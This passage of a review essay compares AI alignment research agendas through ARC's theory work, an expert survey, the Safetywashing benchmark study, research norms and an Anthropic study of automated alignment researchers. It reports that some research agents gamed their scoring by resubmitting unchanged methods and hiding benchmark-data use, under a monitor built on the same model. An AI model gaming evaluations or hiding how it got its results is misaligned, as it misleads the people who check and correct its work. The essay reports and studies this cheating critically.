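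ARC has no complete account of what structure is or how to write it down. Winer says that the researchers do not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". They have spent very little time on real-world inputs, which do not come from a neat mathematical distribution. He thinks the most neglected part of the agenda is the question of what behaviour to reward. He cannot say how mechanistic anomaly detection would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can. ARC directs readers to a series of posts on other obstacles by David Matolcsi, who used to work there.

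Finding the explanations may be the hardest part. Christiano thinks it very likely that networks have good explanations, but more likely than not that finding one is much harder than training the network. If it is, the MSP could be true but of no practical use.

### The worst case as a standard

The other main objection is that ARC's standard rules out methods that would work. A reporter trained on easy cases might well be honest in practice, and Christiano and colleagues called this plausible at first sight. They rejected the strategy because it could fail, without estimating how likely it was to fail.

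ARC's researchers replied in 2021 that a method that works on human-level systems might stop working soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to replace it. They also thought the strict standard made research faster, since a counterexample on paper takes less time than an experiment. In 2026 Christiano estimated a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing methods would break down before broadly superhuman AI, and presented ARC as a backup for that case. He gave ARC about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time.

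Given those numbers, the standard suits ARC but would be a bad rule for the whole field. ARC has reason to be strict, because a backup is little use if it fails in the same circumstances as the main plan. A company that has to train a model this year would be foolish to reject a method only because someone can imagine a world where it fails.

ARC's practice has also become less strict than its reputation suggests. The MSP covers every possible setting of the weights, but the problems ARC has solved concern averages over random cases, so an estimator may do badly on a few of them. Winer says part of the current strategy is trying to turn worst-case problems into average-case ones. The Shallow Review's 2025 entry, *Heuristic explanations*, still lists the target as the worst case, which is accurate about the aim but gives little information about the results so far.

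### One agenda or several

The aim is the part of ARC's agenda that has changed least since 2021. Christiano and colleagues wanted to know when good-looking output hides a bad outcome, and ARC now wants to estimate how often a model would do something terrible that testing would miss. ARC still insists on limiting the extra computing power that safety requires, though less strictly. In 2021 the extra had to be small, whereas Neyman would accept an explanation that takes as long to find as the model took to train.

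Some of the people have stayed too. Mark Xu co-wrote the 2021 report and appears in the Shallow Review's entry four years later. Christiano, the agenda's founder, left for the US AI Safety Institute, where NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* lists him as head of AI safety. ARC developed the MSP, the agenda's most fruitful idea, in 2025 without him in charge, although he still collaborated on some of the work. The agenda is therefore more than his personal project. He has since returned as executive director, and Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reports that he also joined OpenAI's board in September 2026.

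Researchers used to ask how to train an honest reporter, and they judged a method by whether anyone could think of a counterexample. They now ask how to estimate an average, and they judge a method by its error for a given amount of computing. Their mathematics has moved from Bayes nets to cumulants and polynomials. The direct translator was supposed to answer in human terms, but Neyman expects explanations meant for an algorithm to read, which may be as incomprehensible to a person as the network itself.

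By the Shallow Review's criteria of aims, methods or people, this is one agenda, and the review's entry for it lists ELK as a related topic. But evidence against one problem would not necessarily count against the other, which suggests a sharper division. If the MSP were refuted, there might still be another way to train an honest reporter. If no training method could reliably produce a direct translator, the MSP could still be true, and useful to anyone with a good test for catastrophic outputs. Mechanistic anomaly detection was supposed to connect the two, but ARC has mostly set it aside. A funder should therefore treat them as two separate bets by one group, and should not count the theorems about random networks as progress on ELK.

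The second bet is at least easier to prove wrong. A collection of failures could meet the target for 2022, but Christiano now says that if the current approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

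## Scoring all agendas on one scale: surveys, benchmarks and research norms

ARC can judge an estimator by its error, and researchers on emergent misalignment can count hostile answers, but a funder choosing between the two agendas needs a measure that applies to both. The most direct way to get one is to ask experts to rate all agendas on the same scale.

### An expert survey and its promise score

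In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) used one scale to compare 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security. They invited 515 researchers, and 53 of them rated at least one area between December 2024 and March 2025.

Respondents rated their agreement with two statements about an area on a scale from 1 to 5. The importance statement was that solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. The tractability statement was that another $10 million over two years would lead to "significant, measurable advancements". O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the mean importance by the mean tractability to get a promise score out of 25.

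The top area was the study of which new abilities appear as models grow. All three people who rated its importance gave it 5, and the four who rated its tractability gave it 4.25 on average, so its score was 5.00 × 4.25 = 21.25. If one of the three had given 4 for importance, the mean would have been 4.67 and the score about 19.8, which would have put the area third, behind tests of whether models can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (20.22) and tests for deception and scheming (20.19).

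Some of the 76 areas with enough ratings resemble agendas that others had already judged in different ways. In this table, a "model organism" is a model that researchers deliberately give a flaw so they can study it, as Betley's group did.

| Area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 (8) | 4.00 (7) | 17.50 | 13 |
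| Control mechanisms for untrusted models | 4.00 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 17.00 | 15 |
| Misalignment in simplified model organisms | 4.07 (14) | 3.86 (14) | 15.70 | 22 |
| Debate | 4.10 (10) | 3.50 (10) | 14.35 | 32 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 4.25 (8) | 3.25 (8) | 13.81 | 39 |
| Iterated amplification | 4.00 (9) | 3.22 (9) | 12.89 | 47 |
| Decision theory and rational agency | 3.70 (10) | 3.20 (10) | 11.84 | 53 |
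| Feature and circuit analysis | 3.43 (7) | 3.17 (6) | 10.86 | 60 |
| Recursive reward modelling | 3.22 (9) | 3.13 (8) | 10.07 | 63 |

One part of interpretability ranks 13th and another ranks 60th. Debate and recursive reward modelling, which are closely related methods, are 31 places apart. If the survey had listed each of these fields as a single entry, the same opinions would have produced a different ranking.

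The raters also differed from one area to the next, because respondents chose the categories closest to their own expertise and O'Brien and colleagues had mainly invited people whose papers they used as examples of each area. A field whose members judge their own work harshly would therefore rank lower than one whose members are enthusiastic, and nobody can correct for this because the answers were anonymous. The judgements were also quick. The instructions suggested spending about ten minutes on a category of three to seven areas, whereas Dewey spent about 100 hours on MIRI's agenda alone.

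The averages can also hide disagreement. The seven importance ratings for feature and circuit analysis have a mean of 3.43 and a variance of 2.95. Only two sets of ratings fit those figures: three 5s, a 4, two 2s and a 1, or two 5s, three 4s and two 1s. In both cases the experts were split, and nobody gave the middle rating of 3, although the mean is close to it. A funder who read only the mean would wrongly think that the experts found this work moderately important.

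The scores are more useful where many people agreed. Sixteen respondents rated work on detecting hidden or unmeasured abilities in models as both important (4.38) and tractable (4.25), with little variation, which is decent evidence of what researchers close to the subject believe. O'Brien and colleagues ask readers to treat the results as directional. They gave no score to 29 areas with too few ratings, including every area under fairness, ethics, privacy and accountability, so an area's absence from the ranking does not mean experts thought little of it.

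O'Brien and colleagues judge tractability by whether $10 million would bring measurable progress within two years, and they acknowledge that their definitions put slow or expensive research at a disadvantage. Eliciting latent knowledge, for example, ties for 19th place on importance alone but comes 39th on promise, because respondents were less confident that it would make such progress. Six of the top ten areas are about improving evaluations of dangerous capabilities. The survey lists important but less tractable areas separately.

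### Safety benchmarks and general ability

A benchmark described as a test of safety may mostly measure how capable a model is, even though anyone can run it on any model and its results seem not to depend on opinion. A company could then train a larger model and present the higher score as progress on safety. Richard Ren and his co-authors called this *Safetywashing* in their 2024 paper of that name.

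To find out how common the problem was, they first needed a single number for general ability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen benchmarks, such as school mathematics and medical exam questions, and rescaled each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Principal component analysis then gave them the weighted sum on which the models differed most:

capability score of model i = w₁zᵢ₁ + w₂zᵢ₂ + … + wₖzᵢₖ

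where zᵢⱼ is the model's rescaled score on benchmark j and the w's are the weights. This one number captured about 71 per cent of the variation among the chat models.

They then compared each safety benchmark's ranking of the models with the capability ranking, using the Spearman correlation, which is 100 per cent if the two rankings are identical and −100 per cent if one is the reverse of the other. For example, if four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on capability and 1, 2, 4, 3 on safety, the correlation is 80 per cent. In the results below, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model, so a negative correlation means that more capable models tended to do worse on safety.

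| Benchmark | What it rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Right answers about long stories | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing disguised harmful requests | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
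| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. For comparison, mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5 per cent.

One objection is that a safety property can matter even if it improves with capability. A model that states fewer falsehoods is safer for many purposes, whatever caused the improvement. Ren and his co-authors answered that such a property will probably improve anyway as companies build more capable models, so safety researchers should work on problems that will remain. This rule is sensible if the improvement happens without safety work. But the companies with the most capable models may also do the most safety training, and then safety and capability scores would rise together even if the training caused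 all of the safety improvement. The paper partly allows for this by counting a technique as successful if its wide adoption makes robustness improve with scale, after which researchers can move on. A high correlation can therefore mean that a problem never needed safety researchers or that they have already solved it.

A benchmark's correlation with general capabilities is also not enough to judge every method that researchers test with it. Bowman's and Khan's groups both used QuALITY for experiments on oversight. More capable models answer more of its questions about stories correctly, but Khan's group was comparing two methods, debate and a single adviser. *Safetywashing* makes this allowance for the Brier score, which measures how far a model's stated probabilities are from the actual outcomes. Across language models the score mostly tracks accuracy (95.5 per cent), but it can fairly compare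 two ways of improving a single model's probabilities. The paper nevertheless describes many scalable oversight methods as "repackaged approaches to general capability enhancement", which is too strong for experiments that compare methods. Its authors distrusted the norm of holding the model fixed because researchers in other areas had let similar norms lapse.

The figures are for 2024 models such as Llama-3 70B, and the paper recommended rechecking benchmarks as training methods change. Ren later led the work on MASK, a 2025 benchmark that tests whether a model under pressure will say something it knows to be false. Knowing more does not automatically improve a model's score, because honest mistakes do not count as lies.

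### One set of standards for every paper

Another approach is to judge the evidence for every agenda's claims by the same standards. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes eight principles, including releasing code and data, reporting failed experiments, having another team verify major claims, and keeping a record of what remains uncertain. Navaie argues that safety researchers have to show that something will not happen even when someone tries to make it happen, which good average results cannot show.

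In a pilot study, Navaie checked ten alignment papers for five practices. Nine papers discussed their limitations or remaining risks, four reported worst-case or adversarial results, one met the standard for disclosure, and one met the standard for complete reporting. None cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its central claim.

Zero out of ten does not mean that the true rate is zero. The Wilson interval contains every rate p for which the observed share is within z standard errors of p, where z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. When the observed share is zero in a sample of n papers, the largest such rate satisfies

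p = z√(p(1 − p)/n), which gives p = z²/(n + z²) = 3.84/13.84 ≈ 27.8%

A random sample of ten alignment papers could include none with independent verification even if more than a quarter of all alignment papers had it, though this would happen only about 4 per cent of the time.

Navaie concludes that the practice cannot be common. This is plausible, but the calculation assumes a random sample and correct coding, and Navaie coded the papers alone. If a second coder found one verified paper that Navaie missed, the upper bound would rise to 40.4 per cent. The full study is planned to have at least 30 papers and two coders.

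The verification marker also depends on what a paper cites, and a paper with a new result can seldom cite a replication of it. Betley's first paper on emergent misalignment would probably have scored zero on this marker, although other groups soon repeated and varied the experiment. A fairer measure for a young agenda would count later verification.

Common standards can also favour particular subjects. All four papers that reported worst-case or adversarial results were about red-teaming, safety evaluation or robustness, where attacks are the subject of the research. None of the six papers on mechanistic interpretability or training from human feedback reported such results. Replication also means something different for theorems, which are checked more by reading the proof carefully than by repeating the work in a second laboratory.

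Navaie addresses some of this by setting lower requirements when less depends on a claim. Exploratory work only has to label its conjectures, list its uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest, while a claim that a company uses to justify releasing a system has to meet all eight principles. This makes the scheme better for deciding how far to rely on a result than for ranking agendas, because an early agenda could follow every rule that applies to it and still produce nothing useful.

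### Experiment, proof and neither

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, explained in *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025) why some alignment research is harder to judge than the rest. Researchers can check some of it by experiment and some by formal methods such as proof. He calls what remains conceptual research, which people can check only by thinking about it. He considers this a comparatively weak test and notes that people disagree about which existing alignment research is good.

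Most agendas contain more than one of these kinds of research. A competent mathematician can check the proofs about logical induction, but the main disagreement between MIRI and its reviewers in 2016 was over the conceptual question of whether logical induction would help anyone build safer AI. Debate involves all three kinds. Theorists can prove that a protocol works if arguments are stable, and experiments could show how often they are. So far, people can only argue about whether a judge who does well on today's tasks would also do well with a superhuman debater.

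Carlsmith drew this distinction because he wanted to know which research people could safely hand over to AI systems. When people judge a colleague's work, they rely partly on what they know about her, such as whether she is honestly trying to get the right answer. They may have little such evidence about an AI system, so they have to rely more on the work itself. Carlsmith therefore proposes automating the research that people can check by experiment or proof, and using that research to develop better ways of checking the rest.

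### Automated researchers and ten failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) attempted the first part of that plan in an Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten problems to fix, including deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks and reward hacking. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, wrote a short paper describing a training method, and tried it on a small open model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks, without showing the agents any test questions.

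The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved. Domingues and colleagues used the same formula to measure how much worse a model became. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, so a method that achieves half the possible improvement on two benchmarks and none on a third gets zero overall. They also rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's general ability. They compared each model with itself before and after training, so the gains could not come from using a larger model.

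The agents made progress on all ten problems. For each problem, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark withheld from the agents. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, they beat the untrained model on almost every problem. When agents worked towards only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

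Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the ten problems, with up to eight hours for each idea. The best automated method beat the best human one on all seven, and overtook it after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could learn from every attempt. The agents' score was also the best of about 150, so it was probably too high. If 150 equally good methods had random scoring errors with a standard deviation of two points, the highest score would exceed their true score by about five points on average.

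The scoring rule was also hard on untested ideas, since an idea that failed on one benchmark scored zero. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the test of general ability. On the other four, the agents took an average of 8.6 hours to overtake the best human idea. Chen and colleagues say they do not treat this as a direct comparison, and suggest that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

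More boldly, they suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers, because 30 runs that began with a human idea did no better than 30 that did not. But all of these runs had a good deal of guidance from people, who had already chosen the problems, the benchmarks and the rules.

The agents also cheated in 2.4 per cent of the 1,601 runs that Chen and colleagues monitored. Some resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance, and others hid their use of benchmark data. The researchers excluded these cases, but the percentage includes only the cheating they detected. The monitor that approved each method's code was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, so it may have shared their blind spots.

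### Whether measurable work will crowd out the rest

Chen and colleagues chose these problems partly because public benchmarks already existed for them. They contrasted these problems with scalable oversight and eliciting latent knowledge, which are harder to supervise. Cost could lead many funders to make the same choice. An agent costs about $4 an hour in model use, so running five for 48 hours costs $960, plus the computing for training. A single human idea could cost $1,200 at the study's rate of $150 an hour. If those prices hold, a funder will get far more visible results from problems with benchmarks than from those without.

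People could mistake those results for progress on alignment as a whole. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that important parts of alignment research are fuzzy and hard to supervise. Automated work on them could look convincing yet contain serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice, even if no system is sabotaging the research. A company would then be confident in a model that was not aligned. Benchmarks protect against this only where they measure the right thing, which can be hard to know, as the proxies that interpretability researchers used for sparse autoencoders show.

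The case for measurable work is that argument alone has a poor record. The arguments for treating robustness as separate from general capability applied about equally well to older tests with misleading text and to jailbreaks. Yet *Safetywashing* reports an 81.5 per cent correlation with capability for one of those older tests and negative correlations for the jailbreaks. Researchers studying emergent misalignment also used measurements to find mistakes in their own earlier work within about a year, which is much harder when people can only exchange opinions.

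The history of AI supports both sides to some extent. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen (2026) writes that AI has advanced mainly through experiments and benchmark scores, with little theory to explain its successes. That is encouraging for those hoping to make models safer in the same way. But Nguyen adds that it is difficult to tell when a result will generalise without scientific understanding. Companies can often tolerate that uncertainty about a model's usefulness, because customers will soon find the failures. The uncertainty is much more serious if a model might behave well only until it has the chance to do harm.

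Carlsmith suggests that the two kinds of work need not compete, since automated experiments could improve the methods people use to judge conceptual research. Chen and colleagues have not tested this, because all their problems had benchmarks before the agents began. Automation could also help by making human researchers and grants more valuable elsewhere, if agents can do the measurable research for a few dollars an hour. Soares made a similar argument in 2016, when he said MIRI should work on what others would ignore. But funders would have to move the money deliberately. A funder who followed the promise score would tend to keep funding measurable research, because areas score higher when $10 million buys measurable progress within two years.
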